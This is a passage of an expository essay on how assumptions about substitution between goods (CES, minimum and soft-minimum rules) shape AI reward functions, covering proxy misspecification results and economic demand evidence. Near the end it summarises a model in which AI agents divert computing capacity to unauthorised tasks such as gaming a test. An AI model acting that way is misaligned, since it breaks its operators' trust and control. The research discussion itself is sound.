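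If people also prefer mixtures to extremes, a result by Debreu and Koopmans applies. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) gives a computer-checked version and says, roughly, that this preference implies diminishing returns in each separate term. A designer who accepts both assumptions can write the reward as a sum of terms that each have diminishing returns.

Independence fails when one good changes how two others compare. Whether someone would rather have another right shoe or another hour of music depends on how many left shoes they own. A strict minimum also violates independence. If good 3 is the scarcest, extra units of good 1 make no difference, but once good 3 is plentiful, they might. So no sum of separate terms ranks outcomes exactly as the minimum does, although sums with very small σ come close. Independence is probably a tolerable approximation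 for many everyday goods, but it is more doubtful for a good like health, which changes how much people get out of almost everything else.

### Serving the scarcest good

An agent that follows a minimum rule has nothing to gain from sacrificing one good for the others, because the sacrificed good would then determine the score. The agent raises the most lacking good until it reaches the level of the next one, and then raises both together. The designer has to specify which amounts of the goods are in balance, but not how much of one good would make up for losing another.

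The minimum also appeals to people who plan under uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* applies the same two rules when each score is the agent's total reward under a different model of the world. The linear sum averages a policy's total reward over the models, and the minimum is its total reward under the model in which it does worst. A designer who has several rough measures of what people want, and doesn't know which to trust, might choose the minimum for the same reason.

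Researchers who train agents on several objectives often use a relative of the minimum called Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation. For each objective it takes the best level the agent could reach if it pursued nothing else, and measures how far the outcome falls short of it. The agent then makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

minimise the largest of λᵢ × (bestᵢ − xᵢ)

The household robot's best level is 10 for each good. With equal weights, it picks four meals and four beds, a shortfall of 6 on each. If meals count double, it picks six meals and two beds, where the weighted shortfalls are both 8 (2 × 4 and 1 × 8). Other weights make it pick each of the remaining plans. Qiu and colleagues prove that Chebyshev weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise. In their example with two actions, weights of 2 to 1 select the mixture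 that averages 0.6 and 0.4, which no linear weights could select as the only best choice.

Learning algorithms do not always find the solutions that theory predicts. In tests reported in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), linear weights missed solutions on inward-curving parts of the frontier, while Chebyshev weights found several of them but not the whole frontier. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed Chebyshev rule handles such frontiers better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when they also have gaps.

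### The dearest good takes the budget

The minimum has an extreme of its own, which appears when goods differ greatly in cost. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000, one good costs 1 per unit, the other costs 10,000, and people need them in equal amounts. The demand rule from the previous section, with equal weights, gives these purchases:

| σ | Cheap good | Dear good | Share of budget spent on the dear good |
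|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (linear sum) | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| 0 (minimum) | 1 | 1.000 | 99.99% |

Under the minimum rule, the agent buys a single unit of a good when it could have bought thousands. If a town gave such an agent its budget, the agent might spend nearly all of it on the amenity that is hardest to provide, such as quiet beside a motorway, and neglect cheap improvements to parks and libraries. This would be right if people had no use for a better park until the noise stopped, but few people are like that.

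Moving from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5 multiplies the quantity of the cheap good by almost 100 and reduces the quantity of the expensive good by 1 per cent. A designer who wants to protect an expensive good therefore loses very little of that protection by softening the minimum rule slightly. However, the expensive good still takes 99 per cent of the budget at σ = 0.5, so softening the rule does not remove the effect.

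A minimum rule works even worse when nothing can improve the scarcest good. Suppose someone has permanently lost their hearing. As long as hearing remained their lowest good, their score would be the same whether the agent looked after the rest of their life or neglected it, so the agent would have no reason to do anything for them. A linear sum would still reward improvements to their other goods.

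The same indifference causes trouble in less extreme cases. Lampariello and colleagues prove that maximising a minimum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative improves every good. An outcome with four units of each of two goods scores the same as one with four units of the first and nine of the second, so an agent might throw away five units of the second good even when it could keep them without losing any of the first. A designer can break such ties by adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum of the goods to the score.

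### Softer minimum rules

CES functions with σ between 0 and 1 already lie between the minimum and Cobb-Douglas. Machine-learning researchers more often use a formula based on exponentials, the negative log-sum-exp:

S = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−kx₁) + e^(−kx₂) + … + e^(−kx_n))

A larger k makes the formula stricter, and S approaches the smallest x as k grows. When k shrinks towards zero, extra units of all the goods come to count equally, as in a linear sum. Gao and colleagues compare this formula with the geometric mean by looking at how much an improvement to each score raises the total. The next table makes that comparison for three goods in amounts of 1, 4 and 16, showing each good's share of the value added by one small extra unit of each.

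| Rule | Good with 1 | Good with 4 | Good with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 0.1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Geometric mean (σ = 1) | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Minimum | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The exchange rate between two goods depends on the ratio of their amounts in CES functions and on the difference between them in log-sum-exp. Adding 100 to every amount in the table leaves the log-sum-exp rows unchanged but makes the geometric mean almost linear, with shares of 35, 34 and 31 per cent. A designer therefore has to know where zero is when using CES, and how large a difference of one unit is when using log-sum-exp. The geometric mean also requires non-negative scores. Gao and colleagues use it for property scores between 0 and 1 and switch to log-sum-exp for scores measured relative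 to a group average, many of which are negative.

Log-sum-exp can severely limit substitution. Suppose someone has equal amounts of two goods and k is 1. If they lose more than 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) of one good, no amount of the other restores the original score, whether they started with 5 units of each or 5,000. Like the minimum, log-sum-exp also makes an agent spend heavily on expensive goods. With the budget of 10,000 above, an agent with k = 1 spends nearly all of it on the expensive good, buying 0.999 units of that and 10.2 of the cheap one, because the gap between the two amounts never exceeds the natural logarithm of the price ratio, divided by k.

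Smith and colleagues tried four other soft rules, which apply a curve to each objective and then add or average the results. They wanted to avoid very bad outcomes on any objective without having to know an exact exchange rate. Their curves all pass through zero at x = 0, so that an agent can compare an action with doing nothing. With the scaling constant set to 1, the formulas are:

| Name | Formula | Slope at x = −3 | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 3 |
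|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| LELA | 1 − e^(−x) + x | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) above zero, 1 − e^(−x) below | 20.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| SEBA, safety objectives only | −x², for x ≤ 0 | 6 | 0 | Not used |

A sum of ELA terms ranks outcomes exactly as log-sum-exp does with k = 1, since both rise whenever the sum of the e^(−x) terms falls. The other curves are much less like a minimum. LELA and SFELLA penalize losses below zero heavily but give little protection to a good that starts at zero. With the budget of 10,000, a LELA agent buys none of the expensive good and a SFELLA agent buys 0.00005 units of it. These rules suit a designer who sets zero at what people already have and wants to prevent losses.

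SEBA counts task performance linearly and each safety violation as minus its square, so a violation of size 10 cancels out 100 units of performance. But the penalty's slope is zero at zero violation, so a very small violation barely lowers the reward. An agent with this reward will always accept some small violation if it gains any performance by it.

Smith and colleagues compared these rules with a threshold rule, under which an agent brings its safety objective up to a set level before pursuing performance. In a task where the agent carried bottles that broke if dropped, SFELLA averaged 6.5 during training, against 1.8 for the threshold rule and 1.5 for the linear sum. In the box task, SFELLA averaged −10.3 and the threshold rule averaged 10.8. Scaling mattered as much as the shape of the curve. When the researchers multiplied the safety feedback in the bottle task by 100, SFELLA's average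 fell to −3.5 and the linear sum's rose to 6.1. After training, the best of the new rules and the threshold rule performed almost equally well.

Developers have begun to use similar curves for language models. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its curve on the Inada conditions and makes the reward more sensitive to low scores than to high ones. Soft minimum rules can be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied log-sum-exp to the training losses of a standard algorithm and found that one implementation introduced more random variation than the algorithm could control.

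## What happens when the agent's trade-offs differ from ours

Suppose a designer gets the weights right but the elasticity wrong. The table shows the effect in the earlier example, which has a budget of 100, prices of 1 and 2, and equal weights. Each agent buys the combination that is best at its own σ, and each entry gives the utility of that combination to people whose σ may differ.

| Agent's σ | People's σ: infinite | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
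|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (linear sum) | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| 0 (Leontief) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Each column peaks where the agent's σ matches people's. People with a σ of 0.5 get 34.3 from an agent that shares it. An agent acting on σ = 2 gets them 26.7, which is as bad for them as losing 22 per cent of the budget. A linear agent gets them nothing, and a Leontief agent gets them 33.3, a loss of only 3 per cent. Small errors in σ do little harm. A Cobb-Douglas agent also loses people only 3 per cent if their σ is really 0.5 or 2. All the zeros are in the top row, so in this example only a linear agent can leave people with nothing.

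The bottom row is constant because the Leontief agent buys 33.3 units of each good, and any weighted average of equal amounts is that same amount. People therefore get 33.3 whatever their σ and true weights. No other purchase guarantees them as much, which seems like a good reason to err towards treating goods as complements.

### When caution is expensive

The Leontief guarantee equals the budget divided by the sum of the prices, so it shrinks when one good is expensive. If good 2 costs 100 instead of 2, the agent can afford only 0.99 units of each. People with linear preferences, who could have had a utility of 50, lose 98 per cent of it.

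People with σ = 2 would also do badly with the Leontief agent. At that price it gets them 0.99, while a linear agent would get them 25 and the best they could get is 25.3. For these people, the Leontief agent does better than the linear one only while good 2 costs less than three times as much as good 1.

For people with σ at 1 or below, the minimum rule always beats the linear sum, because a linear agent gives them zero at any unequal prices. But a small error towards substitutes is sometimes no worse than an error towards complements. When good 2 costs 100, people with σ = 0.5 could get at most 1.65. An agent with σ = 1 gets them 0.99, exactly what the minimum rule gets them, while an agent with σ = 2 gets them only 0.02.

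With two goods, a Cobb-Douglas agent with equal weights always gives people at least half of the highest CES utility they could have had, at any prices and with any σ. It spends half the budget on each good, so it buys half as much of each as the whole budget could buy. No affordable combination contains more than twice that amount of either good, and doubling both amounts doubles CES utility. With ten goods, the same argument guarantees only a tenth.

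If goods cost about the same to provide, a reward function that errs towards treating them as complements sacrifices little and protects against a worse error. If one good costs a hundred times as much as another, the sacrifice is too large to be worthwhile unless people really can't do without the expensive one.

### Leaving a good out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents the founding model of this kind of error, although it concerns a cruder mistake, a reward that omits some goods altogether. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Every attribute has a lower bound and uses up limited resources. The designer gives the agent a proxy objective to optimise that covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

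They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes people below any given level of utility, however low, if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for any level of utility, the outcomes at or above it that available resources allow form a closed and bounded set. This condition, called compactness, ignores the attributes' lower bounds. Roughly, it means that moving far enough in any direction leads to an outcome that either requires too many resources or is worse than the chosen level.

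Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 units of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. An agent that maximises the sum of those two ends with 7.1 units of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. If the site started with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, optimisation has lowered its utility.

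People in this example have linear preferences, so they treat the four attributes as perfect substitutes, but they still end up worse off. This happens because the limit on resources is curved, so each further unit of revenue takes more resources than the last. If people had Cobb-Douglas preferences, the same final outcome would be worth zero to them.

However, the website cannot do worse than 14.1, because a negative amount of diversity, once squared, would also use up resources. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example with no such limit. People value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and feasible outcomes satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 units of each. If beauty cannot go below 0, an agent rewarded only for happiness chooses 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can go as low as −10, the agent lowers it that far to gain another 0.07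 units of happiness, and the total falls to −5.7.

### Which curvature makes ruin certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. They show that compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, each attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and its sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as its amount grows.

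Sensitivity can fall because people value each extra unit less, or because each extra unit takes more resources to produce. Either can guarantee ruin on its own. The proof is in the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). As the agent moves resources from some attributes to others, the growing ones eventually yield less than some amount b of utility per unit of resources, while the shrinking ones would yield more than a larger amount a. Every further unit moved then lowers people's utility by at least a − b, and these losses never stop.

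As discussed in the previous section, a feasible set that bulges outwards makes a linear agent provide a sensible mixture of goods. This holds only for goods in the reward. If the designer leaves one out, the same bulge helps make the damage certain.

When preferences and costs are both linear, the outcome depends on which good the reward function leaves out. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5. An agent rewarded only for y does exactly what people want. If it were rewarded only for x instead, and y could fall to −100, it would produce 105 units of x and leave people with a utility of −95.

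When goods can't fall below zero, as is true of many, the size of the loss depends on σ. Suppose n goods have equal weights and equal prices, and the agent ignores one of them and divides the budget evenly among the rest. If people's σ is above 1, they keep a fraction ((n − 1)/n)^(1/(σ−1)) of the best attainable utility.

| People's σ | Utility kept, one of two goods omitted | Utility kept, one of ten goods omitted |
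|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 71% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1 or below | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out one good in ten is a minor mistake at σ = 2 and a disaster at σ = 1. A designer who isn't sure they have listed everything people care about would therefore want to know whether σ for the missing goods is likely to be above or below 1.

### Neth's objections

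Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because people can still gain when it holds, if lower bounds limit their losses. In the example with happiness and beauty, if people start with 2 units of each, the agent that ignores beauty raises their total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor. Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every value to between 0 and 1. People rank all outcomes as before and the agent does the same things, yet compactness now fails. This is because compactness depends on the numbers attached to indifference curves, whereas σ depends only on the curves.

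Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that people now have more than the minimum of some good missing from the proxy, and that every feasible outcome with that good at its minimum is worse than the present. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition depends only on how people rank outcomes.

Under CES preferences, Actual Balance holds whenever σ is 1 or below and people currently have some of every good. At higher σ, it depends on what the agent can do. For example, if σ = 2 and people have 50 units of each of two equally weighted goods, Actual Balance fails when the agent can produce more than 200 units of good 1 alone, because people would prefer to give up good 2 to get them.

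Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, including holding the attributes missing from the proxy at their current levels and changing the proxy as the world changes. Under their assumptions, the outcome converges on the best one if the designer always rewards the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, freezes the rest and updates the proxy often enough. This is a formal version of measuring the exchange rates again every few steps. Neth replies that a designer who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires people to know only whether their situation is improving.

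### Counting every good at the wrong rate

A proxy can also include every good and still be wrong. Neth mentions a designer who doesn't know the weights in αx + βy and uses x + y. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this kind of error in general. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that rises with every attribute people care about. It can differ from people's utility only in how it trades the attributes off.

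Their main theorem on these proxies applies when the set of feasible outcomes is bounded. For any level of human utility η, if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people, then some tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to bring their expected utility down to η or lower as the agent becomes more powerful, wherever the agent starts and however it optimises. If no point on the frontier is worth that little, no tradeoff proxy guarantees this. The worst point on the frontier is therefore the worst outcome that a tradeoff proxy can guarantee.

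The easy half of the proof shows that an agent whose reward rises with every good won't stop short of the frontier, because it could still increase its reward. This rules out sheer waste, which some other safeguards don't. In another model in the same paper, for example, training guarantees that the agent's values stay within a small tolerance of people's in all but a tiny fraction of cases. Cross and colleagues show that a fully catastrophic proxy always exists even with this guarantee, because the agent's values can have a narrow spike at the outcome people like least.

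For the other half, we start from any point on the frontier. The outcomes with at least as much of every good as that point form a quadrant with the point at its corner, and no other feasible outcome lies inside it. We can therefore draw an indifference curve that runs just outside the quadrant and touches the feasible set only at the chosen point. An agent with that indifference curve chooses that point.

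The curve in this construction can be nearly L-shaped, so the harmful proxy can be close to a Leontief function with the wrong proportions. A minimum rule protects people only if the designer knows in what proportions they need the goods. Suppose the designer in the original budget example uses a minimum rule that wrongly sets the proportions at 100 units of good 1 for each unit of good 2. People with σ = 0.5 then get a utility of 1.9 instead of the 34.3 they could have had.

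### The restaurant

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its reward rises with both. Cheaper ingredients let the agent make more meals, but the meals are worse.

For example, suppose meals are measured in tens and satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the owners value the two by their geometric mean. Their best outcome is 71 meals with a satisfaction of 7.1, which is worth 7.1 to them. Serving 99 meals with a satisfaction of 1.6 is worth only 4, but it is also on the frontier, so by the theorem some tradeoff proxy leads there. Another leads to 100 meals with a satisfaction of 0, which is worth 0.

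A reward that has this last result is

R = m + s³/1000

where m is tens of meals and s is satisfaction. It rises with both, as a tradeoff proxy must. But raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 adds only 0.001 to the reward, while the lost meals subtract 0.05, and no higher level of satisfaction makes up for the meals it costs. Someone could write such a formula in the belief that cubing satisfaction emphasises it.

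Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that would require assumptions about which value functions training tends to produce. Simpler functions may be more likely, but Cross and colleagues note that the estimate would then depend heavily on how one defines simplicity. They suggest building agents that don't maximise at all, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions.

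### Restricting the proxy to CES

The restaurant's cubic reward isn't a CES function with bowed-in indifference curves. If the designer had to use one, with a limit on σ, less could go wrong. On the restaurant's frontier, an agent with CES weights a₁ for meals and a₂ for satisfaction chooses the ratio

m/s = (a₁/a₂)^(σ/(1+σ))

With equal weights, the agent reaches the best outcome at every σ. For it to end up at the outcome worth 4, the designer would have to get the weight ratio wrong by a factor of 6 with a linear reward, 15 at σ = 2, 37 at σ = 1 and 225 at σ = 0.5. No finite error in the weights reduces satisfaction to zero.

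Limiting σ doesn't help much if the weights can be anything. On a frontier that bulges outwards like this one, some choice of weights still leads a CES agent to any point except the two ends. The designer needs to limit both kinds of error, and the demand rule then gives the worst case. In the example with prices of 1 and 2, suppose people have σ = 1 and could get 35.4:

| What the designer can guarantee about the proxy | Lowest utility people can get |
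|---|---|
| Correct weights, σ no higher than 2 | 33.3 |
| Correct weights, σ no higher than 5 | 16.6 |
| Weight ratio within a factor of 10, σ no higher than 2 | 5.0 |

These figures assume the agent can adjust the amounts gradually. If it has to choose between whole plans, only a limit of 1 or lower ensures that it keeps some of every good.

### Is human value fragile?

These models grew out of an informal argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless detailed human values shape it. A mind with nearly all of our values except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anybody. A mind that put no value on conscious experience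 might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that not every blow would have that effect.

In economic terms, the claim is that several things people value, such as novelty, are essential goods. That requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 or below, but the goods need not be perfect complements. The evidence comes from thought experiments about having none of something, a situation everyday choices tell us little about. People also disagree about these thought experiments. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, reports having friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or a life of optimal experiences inside a machine.

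Carlsmith also discusses Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific kinds of "slightly different" values. Each example removes one value completely, whereas an AI system that learned human values from data might get all of them roughly right. The loss table supports Grace if the agent's reward has bowed indifference curves, since people often lost only a few per cent when an elasticity was wrong by a factor of two, but not if the reward is linear. A linear agent that gives novelty slightly too little weight may provide none of it, just as it would if the designer had left novelty out of the reward.

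A more general argument for fragility is known as extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may agree closely over familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those, where the functions can diverge. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why they would diverge. He also points out that the argument isn't specific to AI. If slightly different values are enough for ruin, then a future optimised for one person's values might be nearly worthless to another.

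The CES model suggests that differences between people's preferences need not be so serious. Suppose two people have Cobb-Douglas preferences over two equally priced goods, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If one spends the whole budget to suit themselves, the other gets 92 per cent of the best attainable utility. With linear preferences and the same weights, the other would get 67 per cent. People with very different weights would lose far more, but in the table, people lost all their utility only when a linear agent acted for those who had essential goods in their preferences.

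Some people hope that selfish desires will saturate as resources grow, leaving room for more generous ones. Carlsmith asks whether, if saturation helps, designers could make an AI's values saturate too. A reward made of power utilities saturates when σ is below 1. For instance, the term −1/x stays below zero however much of the good the agent produces, so the agent soon gains little by sacrificing everything else to produce more of it.

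### Substitution and market discipline

Market prices can restrain a misaligned agent even if nobody corrects its reward, but easy substitution between goods can remove the restraint. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents value profit but also divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. One example has two sectors, software and consumer devices. When the device agent gets more capacity, software becomes scarcer relative to devices and its price rises, which gives the software agent a reason to do more useful work. Wages also rise, which makes useful work less profitable. The price effect is stronger only if the elasticity of substitution between software and devices is below 1 + 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1 per cent more labour. In Pinter's numerical example,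 ℓ is 0.4, so the threshold is 3.5. Above the threshold, giving the device agent more capacity makes the software agent divert more. This elasticity describes how the economy combines the two goods into a final product, so a designer can't change it by rewriting an agent's reward.

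## What market demand shows about substitution

The harm from a wrong elasticity depends on how readily people replace one good with another. Most of the evidence on this comes from shopping. Economists observe how far buyers switch away from a good when its price rises, and estimate σ from that.

A price rise affects buyers in two ways. Other goods become cheaper by comparison, so buyers switch to them (the substitution effect). Buyers can also afford less overall, so they cut back on most things (the income effect). Only the substitution effect shows how well one good replaces another. The economist Eugen Slutsky published a way of separating the two in 1915. The usual modern form of the Slutsky decomposition calculates what people would buy at the new prices if they received just enough money to be as well off as before.

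Take the earlier buyer with σ = 0.5, a budget of 100 and prices of 1 and 2, and let the price of good 2 double to 4:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 41.4 | 29.3 | 100 |
| New prices, with compensation | 51.5 | 25.7 | 154.4 |
| New prices, without compensation | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 |

With compensation, the buyer buys 10 more units of good 1 and 3.6 fewer of good 2, which is the substitution effect. Removing the 54.4 in compensation cuts both purchases by 35 per cent, which is the income effect. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would see the buyer purchasing less of both goods, and might wrongly conclude that good 1 does not replace good 2.

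Economists summarise the substitution effect with the compensated cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases of one good when the price of another rises by 1 per cent and the buyer is compensated. Under CES this equals σ times the budget share of the good whose price rose. Good 2 takes 58.6 per cent of the buyer's budget at the old prices, so the elasticity for good 1 is 0.5 × 0.586, or 0.29. Dividing the compensated elasticity by that budget share therefore gives σ. The same calculation can be done for any pair of goods in any model of demand, and economists call the result the Allen elasticity.

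Studies often report only how purchases of a good respond to its own price, without compensation. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) gives the link to σ under CES:

η = 1 + (σ − 1)(1 − w)

Here η is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and w is the good's budget share. If a household spends 30 per cent of its budget on housing and uses 0.65 per cent less housing for each 1 per cent rise in rents, then σ between housing and everything else is 0.5.

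### Estimating σ from three months of sales

Under CES, a loss of income reduces all purchases in the same proportion, so it leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. Researchers who accept that assumption can skip the compensation and fit a straight line:

ln(x₁/x₂) = constant − σ ln(p₁/p₂)

Suppose a shop sells two brands of coffee and records these ratios of the first brand to the second:

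| Month | Price ratio | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| February | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| March | 1.25 | 0.78 |

From January to March, the logarithm of the price ratio rises by 0.446 and that of the quantity ratio falls by 0.890. The log price ratios are evenly spaced, so the line that best fits all three points has the same slope as the line from the first to the last. That slope is −0.890/0.446, or about −2.0, so the estimate of σ is 2.0.

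The calculation is wrong if something other than price changed sales. Suppose the first brand ran an advertising campaign in March that raised its sales by 30 per cent. The March ratio would be 1.01 instead of 0.78, and the same calculation would give a σ of 1.4. Sellers often raise prices when demand is strong, so this kind of error is common, and it makes goods look less substitutable than they are. Most of the work in a good demand study goes into finding price changes that buyers' tastes did not cause.

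### What each demand system assumes

With more than two goods, researchers usually estimate a demand system, a set of equations that link purchases of each good to all the prices and to total spending. Stata's *demandsys*, a command in a widely used statistics package, fits eight such systems. They differ in what they let the data decide:

| System | When total spending rises | Substitution between goods |
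|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Budget shares stay the same | σ = 1 for every pair |
| CES | Budget shares stay the same | One σ for every pair |
| Nested CES | Budget shares stay the same | One σ within a group, another between groups |
| Almost ideal | Shares change in a straight line with the logarithm of spending | A separate elasticity for each pair, which varies with budget shares |
| Quadratic almost ideal | Shares can rise and then fall | As above |

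An older model, Richard Stone's 1954 linear expenditure system, also sets aside a subsistence amount of each good before dividing the rest of the budget.

The almost ideal system comes from Deaton and Muellbauer (1980), in *An Almost Ideal Demand System*. Its equation for the budget share of good i is

w_i = α_i + γ_i1 ln p₁ + … + γ_in ln p_n + β_i ln(X/P)

where X is total spending and P is an index of all prices. A good with a positive β is a luxury, which takes a larger share of bigger budgets, and a good with a negative β is a necessity. Each γ shows how the share responds to one price. If all the β's and γ's are zero, the shares are constant and the system reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

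The Allen elasticity between goods i and j in this system is 1 + γ_ij/(w_i w_j), leaving out a term that depends on income. If food takes 20 per cent of a budget, housing takes 30 per cent, and γ between them is −0.03, the elasticity is 0.5. If food takes only 15 per cent, the same γ gives 0.33. A single σ for food and housing therefore describes only one point on the demand curve.

The system also allows a test of whether purchases look like the choices of one consistent person. If they do, doubling all prices and total spending should leave purchases unchanged, the compensated effect of bread prices on butter should equal that of butter prices on bread, and a compensated rise in a good's price should never increase purchases of it. Stone's system satisfies all three conditions by construction, so it cannot test them. *Angus Deaton* (2015), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying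 Deaton's Nobel prize, reports that Deaton and Muellbauer's British data violated them. Deaton and Muellbauer attributed this more to flaws in the model than to irrational shoppers. One of those flaws matters for writing a single reward function for a whole population, because people's combined purchases need not look like those of any consistent person, even if each person's preferences are consistent.

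### Why one constant σ usually fails

The plainest failure of CES is its assumption that households buy more of everything in equal proportion as they grow richer. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) found that when an average American household's total spending is 10 per cent higher, it spends 3.7 per cent more on food at home, 8.3 per cent more on manufactured goods and 12 per cent more on services.

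Ignoring income effects can also distort σ. *Estimating Consumption Substitution between Housing and Non-Housing Goods using Macro Data* (2013) points out that estimates for housing tend to be low when they come from individual household records and high when they come from national totals. When the study allowed demand to change with income as well as price, its estimates from national totals fell, because the plain CES regression had attributed some effects of growing wealth to price.

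Because CES has a single σ, it also mispredicts which products buyers switch to. If one brand of ice cream becomes more expensive, the model predicts that its lost sales will go to all other products in proportion to their existing sales, whether they are rival ice creams or frozen peas. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) calls this kind of pattern restrictive. It instead uses nested CES to study a merger of the American supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, because the effect of a merger depends on which shops customers treat as alternatives.

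The elasticity may also change with a product's market share. In the translog system, a relative of the almost ideal system, demand becomes less sensitive to price as that share grows. *Globalization, Markups, and US Welfare* uses this property to estimate how foreign competition affects prices. A plain CES model with many small firms cannot do this because its ratio of price to cost never changes.

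This evidence does not prove that σ itself varies much. Comin and colleagues kept σ constant but let each category of goods respond differently to income, and their estimates of σ were fairly stable. They estimated it at 0.35 for households below the median income and 0.31 for those above it, and at 0.33 before 2005 and 0.25 afterwards. With standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, these differences are too small to mean much. A constant σ might work fairly well in a reward function, provided that the function does not also assume that rich and poor people want goods in the same proportions.

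### Estimates from brands to broad categories

Two brands of coffee replace each other more easily than coffee replaces shoes, and shoes replace coffee more easily than food as a whole replaces housing. If so, σ should fall as the categories get broader. The main estimates fit this pattern:

| Goods compared | Data | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| Products of the same firm | US barcode sales, 100 product groups | 6.9 (median) |
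| Rival firms' products | US barcode sales, 12 product groups | 3.7 (average) |
| The same product from different countries | US imports, 1990–2001 | 3.1 (median) |
| 74 categories of goods and services | 25 EU countries, 1996–2015 | 3 |
| 10 categories of goods and services | 25 EU countries, 1996–2015 | 1 |
| Housing and everything else | US household panel, 1984–2005 | 0.49 |
| Food, manufactured goods and services | 39 countries since the late 1940s | 0.50 to 0.57 |
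| Food at home, manufactured goods and services | US households, 1999–2010 | 0.26 |

The rows come from different methods, so small gaps between them mean little. Studies that apply one method to both narrow and broad categories provide stronger evidence. In the barcode data, products of the same firm were closer substitutes than products of different firms in all 100 groups, and the difference was statistically significant in 82 of them. The method assumes that, once researchers remove what a firm's products have in common, changes in a product's costs are unrelated to changes in its popularity.

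Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains From Variety*, applied a similar method to American imports. They treated the same product from different countries, such as French and Italian wine, as different varieties. When they merged detailed customs categories into much broader ones, the median σ between varieties fell from 3.1 to 2.2.

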